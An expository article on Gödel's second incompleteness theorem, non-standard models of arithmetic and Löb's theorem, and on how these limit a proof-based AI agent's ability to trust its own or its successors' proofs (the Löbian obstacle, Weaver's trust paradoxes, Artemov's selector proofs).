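# Gödel's second theorem, non-standard models and a reasoner's trust in its own consistency

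## What Gödel's second theorem says, and in which models the consistency statement fails

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that if a formal theory is consistent, meaning that it proves no contradiction, and contains a modest amount of arithmetic, then it cannot prove the arithmetical sentence that expresses its own consistency. The Austrian logician Kurt Gödel announced this in an abstract of October 1930, according to *On the depth of Gödel's incompleteness theorem* (2020), and sketched a proof the next year in *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica And Related Systems* (1931). The 1931 paper also contains his first incompleteness theorem, which states that every such theory has a sentence that it can neither prove nor disprove.

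The second theorem bears on how far a reasoner can trust itself. Suppose a machine acts only on what it has proved, so before it opens a valve, it must prove from a fixed list of axioms that doing so is safe. If the axioms were inconsistent, the machine could prove any valve safe, because classical logic derives every sentence from a contradiction. The machine therefore has a reason to look for a proof that its axioms are consistent. But if they are consistent and include enough arithmetic, it cannot prove their consistency from those axioms alone.

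Researchers who study hypothetical AI agents have met the same difficulty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes earlier work on logical agents that must prove that their actions achieve some criterion. In LessWrong's *tiling agents*, an agent's trust in the agents it creates comes from being able to prove that their conclusions will be true. Both sources attribute the obstacle to Löb's theorem, a close relative of Gödel's. How serious the obstacle is depends on what the unprovable sentence means, and determining that requires its exact form.

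### Theories, proofs and models

A formal theory is a set of axioms in a precisely defined language, together with rules of inference. The set may be infinite, as long as a mechanical procedure can decide whether any given sentence is an axiom. A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a rule.

The main example is Peano arithmetic, or PA, the usual first-order theory of the natural numbers. Its language has a symbol for zero, a stroke (′) for "the next number", and symbols for addition and multiplication. A handful of axioms fix how these behave, for instance that zero is not the successor of anything. The rest are instances of induction. For every formula φ(x) of the language, PA has the axiom

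φ(0) ∧ ∀x (φ(x) → φ(x′)) → ∀x φ(x).

"First-order" means that the variables range over numbers, not over sets or properties of numbers. PA therefore has to state induction one formula at a time, which leaves out any property that no formula expresses.

A model of a theory is a structure in which all its axioms are true. For PA, this is a collection of objects with something to serve as zero, as the successor operation, and as addition and multiplication. The standard model of PA consists of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2, 3, ... with their usual arithmetic. When logicians simply call an arithmetical sentence true, they mean true in the standard model. Each ordinary number n has a numeral, a term of the language that names it, written as the symbol 0 followed by n strokes. The numeral for three is 0′′′. Every model of PA contains objects that the numerals name, but nothing said so far rules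 out others.

Gödel's completeness theorem, which he proved shortly before the incompleteness theorems, states that a first-order theory proves a sentence exactly when the sentence is true in all the theory's models. Equivalently, every consistent first-order theory has a model. Aaronson, in *PHYS771 Lecture 3*, describes the construction behind it as "cooking up objects to order as the axioms request them". "Complete" here means that the rules of logic are enough to prove every sentence that holds in all models of the axioms. The axioms can still be incomplete in the sense of the incompleteness theorems, because they leave some sentences true in one model and false in another.

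### Coding proofs as numbers

PA's variables range over numbers, so it can express facts about proofs only if numbers stand in for proofs. R. B. Braithwaite explains the method in an introduction to the English translation of Gödel's paper. Each basic symbol gets a number, and a series with numbers n₁, n₂, …, nₖ is coded as the product of the first k primes raised to those powers in order. If the symbol 0 has number 1 and the symbol = has number 3, the formula 0=0 has the code 2¹ · 3³ · 5¹ = 270. Every number factors into primes in only one way, so anyone can recover the formula from 270. A proof is a series of formulas, so it can be coded in the same way from the codes of its formulas. The one-line proof consisting of 0=0 gets 2²⁷⁰, a number of 82 digits. The size does not matter, because the argument requires only a mechanical way to get from proof to number and back.

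Whether a number x codes a proof in T of the formula with code y is then an ordinary, checkable relation between two numbers. One decodes x and inspects it line by line. A formula of arithmetic, Proof_T(x, y), represents this relation within T. Where n does code a proof of P, T proves Proof_T(n, ⌜P⌝), with ⌜P⌝ as the numeral for P's code. Where n does not, T proves the negation. From this formula come two abbreviations:

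- □P is the sentence ∃x Proof_T(x, ⌜P⌝): some number codes a proof of P in T.
- Con(T) is the sentence ∀x ¬Proof_T(x, ⌜0=1⌝): no number codes a proof of 0=1 in T.

The choice of 0=1 is a convenience. PA refutes 0=1, so any theory containing PA that proves 0=1 is inconsistent. Conversely, an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including 0=1.

Much of the later dispute concerns the difference between Con(T) and its instances, which Grobner (2026) explains in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*. If T is consistent and contains a weak base of arithmetic, T proves that 0 does not code a proof of 0=1, that 1 does not, and so on for each ordinary number, since each case is a finite computation. But T cannot prove Con(T), the single sentence with "for all x" in front.

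### The first theorem

Gödel's first theorem applies to any consistent theory T that contains a small amount of arithmetic and whose axioms a machine can recognise. Robinson arithmetic, a system of seven axioms without induction, is enough. The theory need not be explicitly about numbers. ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, qualifies because one can translate arithmetic into it. The theorem does not apply to very weak theories, such as the theory of addition without multiplication, which proves or refutes every sentence in its language.

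The proof uses a sentence that is equivalent to its own unprovability, which exists by the diagonal lemma. For any formula A(x), let B(x) be the formula "the result of putting the numeral for x into the formula with code x has property A", and let b be the code of B. Let D be the sentence that results from putting the numeral for b into B. By construction, D is equivalent to A applied to the code of the sentence that results from putting the numeral for b into the formula with code b. That formula is B, so the sentence is D, and T proves D ↔ A(⌜D⌝).

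With "is not provable in T" for A, the lemma yields the Gödel sentence G, for which T proves

G ↔ ¬□G.

Suppose T proved G. Some number would then code the proof, so T would prove □G. But T would also prove ¬□G from G and the equivalence, so T would be inconsistent. Therefore a consistent T does not prove G.

Suppose instead that T proved ¬G. Then T would prove □G, the statement that some number codes a proof of G. No number does, as the last paragraph showed, and T proves this of each number individually. T would therefore have proved a false sentence of the form "there is a number with such-and-such a checkable property", which a consistent theory can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* calls a theory 1-consistent if it proves no false sentence of this form. The argument needs T to be 1-consistent to show that ¬G is unprovable too. In 1936 J.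 Barkley Rosser found a different sentence that T can neither prove nor refute as long as T is consistent.

If T is consistent, G is also true, because it is equivalent to "no number codes a proof of G", and no ordinary number does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises caution about the claim, common in popular accounts, that G "says of itself" that it is unprovable. The lemma provides only an equivalence that T can prove, and two sentences can be provably equivalent without meaning the same thing.

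### The second theorem

The first half of that argument assumed only that T is consistent. Gödel's idea was to carry out this half within T, so that T proves "if T is consistent, then G is not provable". If T also proved its own consistency, it would prove that G is not provable, and hence prove G. But a consistent T does not prove G, so it does not prove its own consistency.

To make this rigorous one does not have to formalise the whole of the first theorem in T. Three properties of □, the derivability conditions, are enough:

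- **D1.** If T proves P, then T proves □P.
- **D2.** T proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q).
- **D3.** T proves □P → □□P.

*The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of lecture notes on logic, gives the derivation in full. Slightly shortened, it shows that T proves each of these lines:

1. G → (□G → 0=1), from the equivalence that defines G.
2. □(G → (□G → 0=1)), from line 1 by D1.
3. □G → (□□G → □(0=1)), from line 2 by D2, used twice.
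4. □G → □□G, by D3.
5. □G → □(0=1), from lines 3 and 4.
6. ¬□(0=1) → ¬□G, from line 5 by contraposition.

The left side of line 6 is Con(T) and the right side is equivalent to G, so T proves Con(T) → G. For the converse, if T proved 0=1 it would prove everything, including G, and T can verify this. So T proves that G and Con(T) are equivalent, and a consistent T proves neither. Gödel pointed out that the argument is constructive, so anyone with a proof of Con(T) in T could turn it step by step into a contradiction.

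The main work is showing that a given theory T meets the conditions. D1 holds because any particular proof can be checked within T, and D2 because two proofs can be joined end to end. D3 requires formalising the reasoning behind D1 inside T, which takes about a dozen pages of detail for PA. *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* (2021) explains that this is the hard part even with modern proof-checking software. The conditions make it unnecessary to formalise the whole first theorem inside the calculus, but D3 still requires formalising a key piece of it. Gödel promised the details in a sequel that never appeared. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays published the first full proof in 1939, for one particular theory, and Martin Löb gave the conditions their present form in 1955. This proof needs some induction, so Robinson arithmetic is too weak for it, while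 PA has more than enough.

The conditions also show that the theorem depends on which formula expresses "provable". Rosser's version of □ counts a proof of P only if no smaller number codes a proof of not-P. If T is consistent, this version picks out exactly the same sentences as the ordinary one, but T can prove that 0=1 is not provable in Rosser's sense. The first theorem needs only a formula that picks out the right sentences, while the second also needs that formula to behave like provability inside T. From here on, □ and Con(T) have their standard form.

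### Numbers larger than every ordinary number

The unprovability of Con(PA) has a counterpart in terms of models, which involves a model of PA other than the standard one. The usual construction of such a model uses the compactness theorem: if every finite part of a collection of first-order sentences has a model, so does the whole collection. This follows from the completeness theorem, by which a collection without a model is inconsistent. A proof of a contradiction is finite, so it uses only finitely many of the sentences, and those sentences would have no model.

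We add a new name, c, to the language of PA, and we add the axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on, one for each numeral. Any finite part of the enlarged theory mentions only finitely many numerals, so the ordinary numbers satisfy it if c names a number larger than all of those mentioned. The whole theory therefore has a model, by compactness. All the axioms of PA are true in that model, and c names an object larger than every ordinary number.

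PA proves that every number except zero has a predecessor, so the model contains c−1, c−2 and so on, as well as c+1, c+2 and so on. None of these is an ordinary number, since if c−5 were, c would be too. Together with c, they form a block that extends without end in both directions, like the positive and negative whole numbers. The object 2c lies in a higher block, and there is another block halfway between c and 2c. All the blocks lie above the ordinary numbers. There is no lowest block, and between any two blocks there is another.

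Induction does not rule out a model with non-standard numbers, because PA has induction only for properties that a formula of its language can express. If some formula were true of exactly the ordinary numbers, induction would imply that every number in the model is ordinary, since zero is ordinary and so is the successor of any ordinary number. The model contains non-standard numbers, so there is no such formula.

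Con(PA) is true in some non-standard models. Starting the construction from the set of all true sentences of arithmetic, instead of from PA, gives a model that has infinitely large elements but agrees with the standard model on every sentence, including Con(PA). Gödel's theorem is needed to get a model in which Con(PA) is false.

### A model of PA in which Con(PA) is false

PA does not prove Con(PA). Adding ¬Con(PA) to PA as an axiom therefore gives a consistent theory, because if PA + ¬Con(PA) led to a contradiction, PA would prove Con(PA). By the completeness theorem, PA + ¬Con(PA) has a model M. Every axiom of PA is true in M, and so is the sentence "some x codes a proof of 0=1". M therefore contains an element a that satisfies the formula Proof_PA(x, ⌜0=1⌝).

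The element a must be non-standard, because for each ordinary number n, PA proves that n does not code a proof of 0=1, and whatever PA proves is true in M. Grobner proves this for any consistent theory that contains a moderate fragment of PA. Con(PA) fails in M because "for all x" ranges over both standard and non-standard numbers, as *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020) puts it.

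An actual proof is a finite list of finite formulas, so its code is an ordinary number. The non-standard element a therefore codes no actual proof. Decoding a gives something that satisfies, within M, the arithmetical description of a proof, but seen from outside M it has infinitely many lines or lines of infinite length. For every finite list of its own axioms, PA proves that the list is consistent, a result that Grobner traces to Andrzej Mostowski and others. So the "proof" coded by a cannot rest on any finite list of genuine axioms. It must use an "induction axiom" for a "formula" with more symbols than any finite number, which no reasoner could write down and which is not an axiom of PA.

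The sentence 0=1 is false in M, because M is a model of PA and PA proves that 0 and 1 are different. M does contain an object that fits the arithmetical description of a proof of a contradiction, but no contradiction is true in M.

Some theories T are strong enough to prove the completeness theorem for themselves, and so can prove that "T is consistent" is equivalent to "T has a model". For these theories, *On some generalizations of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem* (2026) restates the second theorem as the claim that if T is consistent, T cannot prove that it has a model.

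### Truth, consistency and soundness

If T is consistent, no ordinary number codes a proof of 0=1, so Con(T) is true in the standard model, and so is the Gödel sentence G, which T proves equivalent to it. Their negations, ¬Con(T) and ¬G, can be true only in non-standard models. People sometimes reverse this and take Con(T) or G to be false of the ordinary numbers and true only in a non-standard model.

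The theorem is no evidence that T is inconsistent, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the one that expresses its consistency. So among the theories the theorem covers, the consistent ones are exactly those that do not prove their own consistency. For example, a reasoner who learned that PA does not prove Con(PA) could conclude that PA is consistent.

"Unprovable" here means unprovable in T, so another theory may still prove T's consistency. ZFC proves Con(PA), and so, trivially, does PA with Con(PA) added as an axiom. That extended theory cannot prove its own consistency, though, and adding its consistency sentence as a further axiom produces a theory with the same limitation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that many theories can be conclusively argued to be consistent, just not from inside the theory. But someone who doubts ZFC is unlikely to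 be persuaded by a proof of its consistency from stronger axioms. Hilbert had hoped to prove the consistency of strong theories from much weaker "finitary" ones that everybody accepts. The second theorem rules this out wherever the weaker theory's proofs are available in the stronger one. In 1931 Gödel thought Hilbert's aim might still be achievable, since there might be finitary proofs that cannot be stated in the systems he had treated.

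Consistency is, besides, less than a reasoner would like to have. A theory is sound if every arithmetical sentence it proves is true in the standard model. A sound theory is consistent, but a consistent theory need not be sound, and Gödel already remarked that some consistent systems prove their own inconsistency. PA + ¬Con(PA) is one of them. (This is also why consistency alone does not guarantee that a theory leaves ¬Con(T) unproved, a point made in *On the depth of Gödel's incompleteness theorem*. For PA, soundness guarantees it.)

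The difference matters in practice for the machine with the valve. Suppose its axioms are consistent and it proves a universal claim whose instances can be checked by computation, such as that its control program never outputs "open" while the pressure is above the limit. That claim is true, because the machine could find any exception by computation and prove it, so its axioms would be inconsistent. But if the machine proves that a cooling routine will eventually finish, consistency does not guarantee that it will. For example, PA + ¬Con(PA) proves that a search through all proofs in PA will eventually find a contradiction, but the search runs for ever. To rely on conclusions of this second kind, the machine needs its axioms to be sound, or at least 1-consistent, which is a stronger condition than Con(T).

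Inconsistent axioms would prove Con(T), and by Gödel's theorem only inconsistent axioms could, so a proof of Con(T) from the machine's own axioms would have shown that they were inconsistent. Yet Con(T) is true if the axioms are any good, and it appears to express something that anyone who relies on them already takes for granted. It is not obvious what the machine is missing when it cannot derive Con(T). It may lack a warrant for relying on any of its proofs, or it may lack only an assurance about infinitely large objects, none of which is a proof that the machine or anyone else could produce.

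## The view that a reasoner cannot vouch for its own proofs

A machine that reasons in a theory T and writes out every proof itself never needs Con(T). It proves from its axioms that opening a valve is safe, and then it opens the valve. Gödel's theorem becomes a problem when the machine has to rely on a proof it has not written out, perhaps because another machine holds the proof, because the proof is too long, or because only a future version of the machine will find it. The machine then has □P, the sentence that a proof of P exists, and to derive P it needs □P → P, an instance of the soundness schema. By Löb's theorem, T proves □P → P only if T already proves P, so the instances it can prove don't help the machine.

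### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem states that if a theory T containing PA proves □P → P ("if P is provable in T, then P"), then T proves P. So T can prove that a proof of P would be reliable only if T also proves P itself.

Löb's theorem began as the answer to a question Leon Henkin asked in 1952, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts. Gödel had used a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability. Henkin asked whether a sentence B equivalent to its own provability is provable. Three years later Löb showed that T proves B, because half of the equivalence is □B → B and his theorem applies to it.

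Suppose T proves □P → P, where □ means provability in T. The theorem then follows from Gödel's second theorem, applied to T with ¬P as an extra axiom.

1. T + ¬P proves ¬□P, because ¬P and □P → P together imply it.
2. If T + ¬P were inconsistent, T would prove P. T can carry out this simple piece of reasoning, so T proves ¬□P → Con(T + ¬P).
3. From steps 1 and 2, T + ¬P proves Con(T + ¬P), its own consistency.
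4. By the second incompleteness theorem, T + ¬P is therefore inconsistent.
5. So T proves P.

Conversely, Gödel's second theorem follows from Löb's theorem. If P is 0=1, then □P → P is equivalent to Con(T), so by Löb's theorem T proves Con(T) only if it proves 0=1.

A direct proof uses the derivability conditions D1 to D3. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence L for which T proves L ↔ (□L → P). Given the assumption that T proves □P → P, T also proves each of these lines:

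1. □L → (□□L → □P), from the equivalence for L, by D1 and D2.
2. □L → □□L, by D3.
3. □L → □P, from lines 1 and 2.
4. □L → P, from line 3 and the assumption.
5. L, from line 4 and the equivalence for L.
6. □L, from line 5 by D1.
7. P, from lines 4 and 6.

Löb's theorem applies only when T proves □P → P, but it is easy to misread as the implication (□P → P) → P. Eliezer Yudkowsky built a puzzle on this mistake in *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*. By propositional logic, the implication would give ¬□P → P, so every unprovable sentence would be true, including 2 = 1. If □P → P is only a supposition, the proof fails at line 6, because D1 applies only to theorems of T. L follows from the supposition but need not be a theorem, so the step to □L is unjustified. T does prove □(□P → P) → □P, a formal version of Löb's theorem. An agent that reasons in T can therefore work out that the theorem applies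 to it, but it remains bound by the theorem.

Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, report proofs of both theorems, checked in the proof assistant Lean 4 and carried out entirely within arithmetic. The earlier Isabelle proof of the second theorem used finite sets instead of numbers. Their version of the second theorem covers every consistent arithmetical theory that has a suitably definable set of axioms and includes IΣ₁, a fragment of PA that allows induction only for formulas of roughly the form "some number has a certain checkable property". A designer who hopes to avoid the theorem by weakening PA would have to give up even this much induction or change the theory in some other way.

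### An agent that acts only on proofs

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to AI in *Tiling agents for self-modifying AI, and the Löbian obstacle* (2013). Their agent has a goal and a theory T, and performs an action only after proving in T that the action meets the goal, unless the action changes nothing of importance. "Tiling" means the agent builds successors like itself.

Suppose the agent considers building a successor that uses the same theory and obeys the same rule. Building the successor is an action, so the agent must first prove that this action meets the goal.

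1. The agent reads the successor's program and proves in T that the successor performs an action b only if T proves "b meets the goal". Write this as □(b meets the goal).
2. To approve the successor, the agent has to prove that any action b that the successor performs does meet the goal.
3. To get from step 1 to step 2, it needs □(b meets the goal) → (b meets the goal) for the actions open to the successor.
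4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this for an action b only if T already proves that b meets the goal.

So the agent can complete the argument if every action open to its successor meets the goal and T proves this, but then the successor would not need to check anything before acting. If T is sound and some of the actions would be disastrous, such as opening a valve under pressure, the argument fails at step 3, a failure known as the Löbian obstacle.

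The agent could also predict its successor's actions and prove for itself that each one is good, but the usual reason to build a successor is to find actions and proofs that the builder cannot. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley that studied the problem for several years, treated this case as central. MIRI's *New report* (2015) starts from the expectation that self-improving agents may far surpass human intelligence, and examines how the first agent in such a series could reason reliably about the later ones.

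In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) work the problem out for a more detailed design. A component called the suggester, which need not be trustworthy, proposes an action together with a formal proof in T that the proposed action's expected utility is at least that of a default action. A second component checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent performs the proposed action. Otherwise it performs the default, which may be to do nothing.

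The designers can see that this agent does at least as well as the default, because it either performs the default action or performs one that T proves is no worse, and the designers believe what T proves. Suppose the agent wants to replace itself with a new version built in the same way. It tries to give the designers' argument inside T and can show that "either the new version performs its default action, or T proves that its action is no worse". It then needs the step "if T proves this, it is true", which the designers assumed. By Löb's theorem, a theory that proved this step for every action would also prove that no action is worse than the default, so the default would have to be the worst possible policy. If T is ZFC, it lacks this step, and the agent cannot justify the rewrite by this argument.

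Leaving the program unchanged is no exception, because this framework treats it as another choice of next version. Fallenstein and Soares find the same problem in a close variant of the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is an improvement. The rewrite has to be better than the machine's default, which is to continue as a Gödel machine. But the machine cannot prove that its own theory is consistent, so it cannot rule out that its future self will accept any policy at all, which might by luck be the best one. It therefore cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than the default.

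One objection is that real agents will mostly not reason about the world by formal proof. Fallenstein and Soares agree that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about a physical environment, but reply that it is a natural tool for reasoning about a program's source code. They add that a self-improving system would probably use it where it needed very high confidence in some property of its successor. The obstacle is therefore relevant to one part of such a system's reasoning, but a system that never requires a proof would not necessarily run into it.

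### Adding the missing principle as an axiom

The simplest response is to give the agent the principle it lacks. Using the diagonal lemma, we can define an extension of ZFC whose axioms include every instance of the soundness schema for the extension itself. But such a theory proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent.

Fallenstein and Soares use an example that needs almost no logic to show what goes wrong when an agent trusts its own proofs. The agent wants somebody to press a button at some point, and it does not care when. At each step it can press the button, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step with the same program. It reasons that if it waits, at the next step it will either press the button or have proved that the button will get pressed anyway. Because it trusts its own proofs, it concludes that the button will get pressed in both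 cases, so it can wait. It reasons the same way at every later step, so the button is never pressed. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox and note that it also affects a proposal that replaces proofs with probabilities.

An agent that uses ZFC avoids this problem because it cannot prove that waiting is acceptable, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares describe the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's way of solving the procrastination paradox. This complicates the case that the agent has lost something, because the principle it cannot prove would let it approve good successors but, without restriction, would also let it put off a task forever. Ideally, the agent would have a restricted form of trust that lets it approve good successors but not endless delay.

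### A chain of weaker successors

An agent can prove that a theory weaker than its own is sound. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ together with the soundness schema for Tₙ, which contains, for each formula φ, the axiom "for every number k, if Tₙ proves φ(k), then φ(k)". All these theories are consistent if ZFC is consistent with the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite number too large for ZFC to prove that it exists. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, because T₇ contains the instances of "if T₆ proves it, it is true" that the argument needs. That successor can approve one that uses T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites the agent uses T₀, and the series contains no weaker theory for its next successor.

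A larger starting number only postpones the end. Starting from the theory that combines T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on without end does not help either. That theory proves each Tₙ sound but not itself, so the agent has to choose some particular Tₙ for its successor, and n is finite. One can continue the series of theories past this point by numbering them with ordinals, which extend counting into the infinite, but every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so the sequence of successors still ends.

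The successors also become worse at mathematics. The hydra game gives an example for the same series with PA at the bottom. In this game, a player cuts heads off a branching tree, and the tree grows new ones by a fixed rule. Whichever heads the player cuts, the tree eventually has none left. PA can prove this for trees of any given height, and it can prove that such a proof exists for every height, but it cannot prove the general statement about all heights. PA together with its soundness schema can, because the schema allows the step from "for every height there is a proof" to "it is true for every height". A parent that uses the stronger theory can therefore prove a fact about hydras that its successor, using PA, cannot.

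The descent is a feature of this particular series of theories. Later constructions avoid it by putting conditions on what an agent may conclude from its successor's proofs.

### Four failures of trust

The missing step is also a problem for an agent that never builds a successor. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, considers a machine M that reasons in a theory T and may perform some action once it has proved a given sentence A. He describes four situations, mostly adapted from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, in which M seems entitled to act but cannot.

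He calls the first of them a failure of naturalistic trust. M builds an assistant that searches for proofs in the same theory T, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. M knows exactly how the assistant works, so it can conclude □A, but it cannot conclude A. It has to fetch the proof and check it line by line, though it already knows the check will succeed.

Reflective trust fails even when M has no assistant. M may find a short proof that A is provable, and even a procedure that would certainly produce the proof of A, when that proof is far too long for M to write out. M is then in the same position with its own future work as it was with the assistant's.

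Weaver points out that changing the licence fixes both problems. The designers program M so that whenever A permits an action, □A permits it too. M can then act on the assistant's report, or on its own short proof that a long one exists. This adds no axiom to T, so Löb's theorem is no obstacle.

However, the change is safe only if T is more than consistent. If T is sound and proves □A, then a proof of A exists and A is true. But the theory PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent and still proves its own inconsistency, and hence that every sentence is provable in it. Under the changed licence, a machine with these axioms could perform any action. So the designers have to be confident that T is at least 1-consistent, and they have to get that confidence from somewhere other than T.

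The changed licence does not solve the problem of disjunctive trust, which Weaver credits in this form to Cameron Freer. M might prove the disjunction A ∨ □A without being able to prove A, □A, □□A, or any longer sentence of this kind. M should act if A is true, and also if A is provable, since what is provable is true. But M cannot find out which holds, and its licence does not cover the disjunction.

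The consistency statement is an example. T proves Con(T) ∨ □Con(T), because if T is inconsistent, it proves everything, including Con(T). But if T is 1-consistent, it proves neither Con(T) nor □Con(T). Suppose M runs a routine that looks for contradictions among its theorems, and may switch the routine off once it has established Con(T). Someone who trusts T will think M should switch it off. Yet every theory of the relevant kind proves its own version of this disjunction, whether it is consistent or not, so the proof is no evidence that T is consistent, and M's refusal to switch the routine off is not obviously a mistake.

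Weaver shows that a more generous licence, allowing M to act on A whenever it proves a sentence that becomes A when "provable" is deleted, would let M act on falsehoods. PA proves that if PA proves its own consistency, then PA is inconsistent. Deleting the references to provability turns this theorem into "if PA is consistent, then 0=1", which is false. Adding a truth predicate to T does not help either. If the predicate applies to sentences that contain it, the result is inconsistent, and if it does not, it fails to cover the new proofs that M can give by using it.

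### No consistent theory is reflectively coherent

Weaver's remaining case concerns a licence that requires a general statement, ∀n A(n), for example that a control program behaves safely on every input. M may be able to prove A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on, each by a separate computation, without being able to prove ∀n A(n). There is nothing wrong with that. Perhaps, for every n, no run of a hundred nines begins among the first n digits of π, but for no general reason, so that each n has to be checked separately. It is more puzzling that M still cannot conclude ∀n A(n) when it has proved that it can prove every instance. This is the sentence ∀n □A(n), where the numeral for n is substituted into A.

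Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether one could design a theory that avoids this. Such a theory would be reflectively coherent, meaning that whenever it proved ∀n □A(n), it would also prove ∀n A(n). Weaver answers that no consistent theory has this property if it contains PA and a machine can list its axioms.

Let A(g) be the formula "g does not code a proof of 0=1 in T". The following argument can be carried out in T for any number g.

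- Either g does not code a proof of 0=1. A finite computation can check this, and T can prove the result of any such computation, so T proves A(g).
- Or g does code a proof of 0=1. Then T is inconsistent and proves every sentence, so T proves A(g).

In both cases A(g) is provable. This reasoning needs only as much arithmetic as the proof of D3, so T can carry it out and prove ∀g □A(g). If T were reflectively coherent, it would also prove ∀g A(g), which is Con(T), and by Gödel's second theorem T would be inconsistent.

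The changed licence does not solve this problem. It lets M act on a proof of □(∀n A(n)), the claim that there is one proof of the general statement, but M has only ∀n □A(n), the claim that there is a separate proof for each number. Weaver still thinks it reasonable to expect M to accept this as a licence for whatever ∀n A(n) permits. His own remedy gives M a notion of warranted assertion, distinct from provability, and a different logic.

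### Proofs with a non-standard code

We can use models to see why T cannot take the step from □P to P. Suppose T does not prove P. By Löb's theorem it does not prove □P → P either, so T + □P + ¬P is consistent and has a model. In that model P is false, but some element satisfies the formula "x codes a proof of P". Like the "proof" of 0=1 in a model where Con(PA) is false, this "proof" has a non-standard code, so no one, including the assistant, could have written it. When M proves □P, the proof of P could still be ordinary or non-standard, because "there is an x" covers both.

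The case split works in these models too. Take a model of T in which Con(T) is false, and let a be a non-standard element of it that codes a "proof" of 0=1. The sentence ∀g A(g) is false, because A fails for a. But ∀g □A(g) is true, even for a, because every sentence has a "proof" in a model that contains a "proof" of 0=1.

Because the assistant's memory is finite, M can exclude the non-standard numbers by calculating a number N larger than the code of any proof the assistant could store. T proves "if some number below N codes a proof of A, then A". This is because if one of these finitely many numbers codes a proof of A, T proves A, and otherwise T proves that none of them does. M can then conclude A from the assistant's report. But going through all these numbers would take vastly longer than checking the assistant's proof line by line, so this argument saves M no work.

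The obstacle to naturalistic and reflective trust is therefore labour, at least when an ordinary proof exists, because M could write out or check that proof with enough time. Weaver notes that with ∀n □A(n), there may be no amount of time that is enough. The proofs of A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on have no common upper bound, so M cannot exclude the non-standard ones by fixing a number N in advance, and T may have no proof of ∀n A(n) for M to find.

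## The view that the unprovable sentence says more than consistency

M cannot conclude P from □P because the proof might have a non-standard code. Sergei Artemov, a logician at the City University of New York, has argued since 2019 that non-standard codes have no bearing on whether PA is consistent. He accepts Gödel's theorem but disputes the usual conclusion that PA cannot prove its own consistency. In his view, Con(PA) is stronger than the consistency of PA, so the theorem does not rule out such a proof, and PA can in fact prove its consistency. Artemov (2026) adds in *Provability of Consistency* that this removes a supposed logical barrier to self-verifying AI.

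### Consistency as a series

Every actual proof in PA has an ordinary number as its code. Let C(x) be the formula ¬Proof_PA(x, ⌜0=1⌝), "x does not code a proof of 0=1". Artemov takes the consistency of PA to be the infinite series

C(0), C(1), C(2), …

with one sentence for each numeral, whereas Con(PA) is the single sentence ∀x C(x). The two agree in the standard model but not in the models of PA where Con(PA) is false, because PA proves every member of the series. For the same reason, adding the whole series to PA as axioms changes nothing, while adding Con(PA) gives a stronger theory.

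Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, calls the usual inference from Gödel's theorem a strengthening fallacy, because PA's inability to prove the stronger statement does not show that it cannot prove the weaker one. He attributes the weaker reading to Hilbert, for whom a general statement about numbers asserted something only once a numeral was given. Hilbert wrote in 1934 that Gödel's results had not refuted his programme, and Artemov holds John von Neumann responsible for spreading the opposite view.

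### Selector proofs

A series has infinitely many members, so one has to decide what counts as a proof of it. It is not enough that PA proves each member, because the argument that it does so may go beyond PA's own means. For example, all theorems of PA are true in the standard model and 0=1 is not, so each C(n) is true and PA can confirm it by computation. This argument relies on a notion of truth that PA cannot define. A proof of ∀x C(x) would be enough, but Artemov considers it more than the series requires and proposes a requirement between the two.

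Let F₀, F₁, F₂, … be a series of formulas that a primitive recursive function lists. (A function is primitive recursive if a program can compute it using only loops whose number of rounds is fixed before they start. Such a program always halts.) A selector proof of the series in a theory T is a pair ⟨s, v⟩:

- The selector s is a primitive recursive function that computes, for each number n, the code of a proof of Fₙ in T.
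- The verifier v is an ordinary finite proof in T that the selector always succeeds, that is, a proof of ∀x Proof_T(s(x), ⌜Fₓ⌝).

A selector proof is a finite object, and a machine can check whether a given pair is one.

Artemov argues that mathematicians have used selector proofs all along. One example is the proof of complete induction, the principle that if a property holds of a number whenever it holds of all smaller numbers, then it holds of every number. PA has no variables for properties, so no single sentence of PA expresses the principle. The textbook proof is a recipe that takes a formula ψ and applies ordinary induction to the formula "ψ holds of every number below x". The recipe is the selector, and the observation that it works for any ψ is the verifier.

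Another example, closer to the dispute, uses a sequence of theories that starts with PA. Each later theory adds the consistency sentence of the one before it, and PA^ω is the union of them all. Any derivation in PA^ω uses finitely many axioms, so it is already a derivation in one of the theories in the sequence. That theory's consistency sentence is an axiom of PA^ω, so the derivation does not end in 0=1. This argument is a selector proof in PA^ω of the consistency series for PA^ω, although by Gödel's theorem PA^ω does not prove Con(PA^ω).

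Selector proofs do not give PA any new theorems. The reason is a principle called explicit reflection: for every ordinary number n and every sentence P, PA proves

Proof_PA(n, ⌜P⌝) → P.

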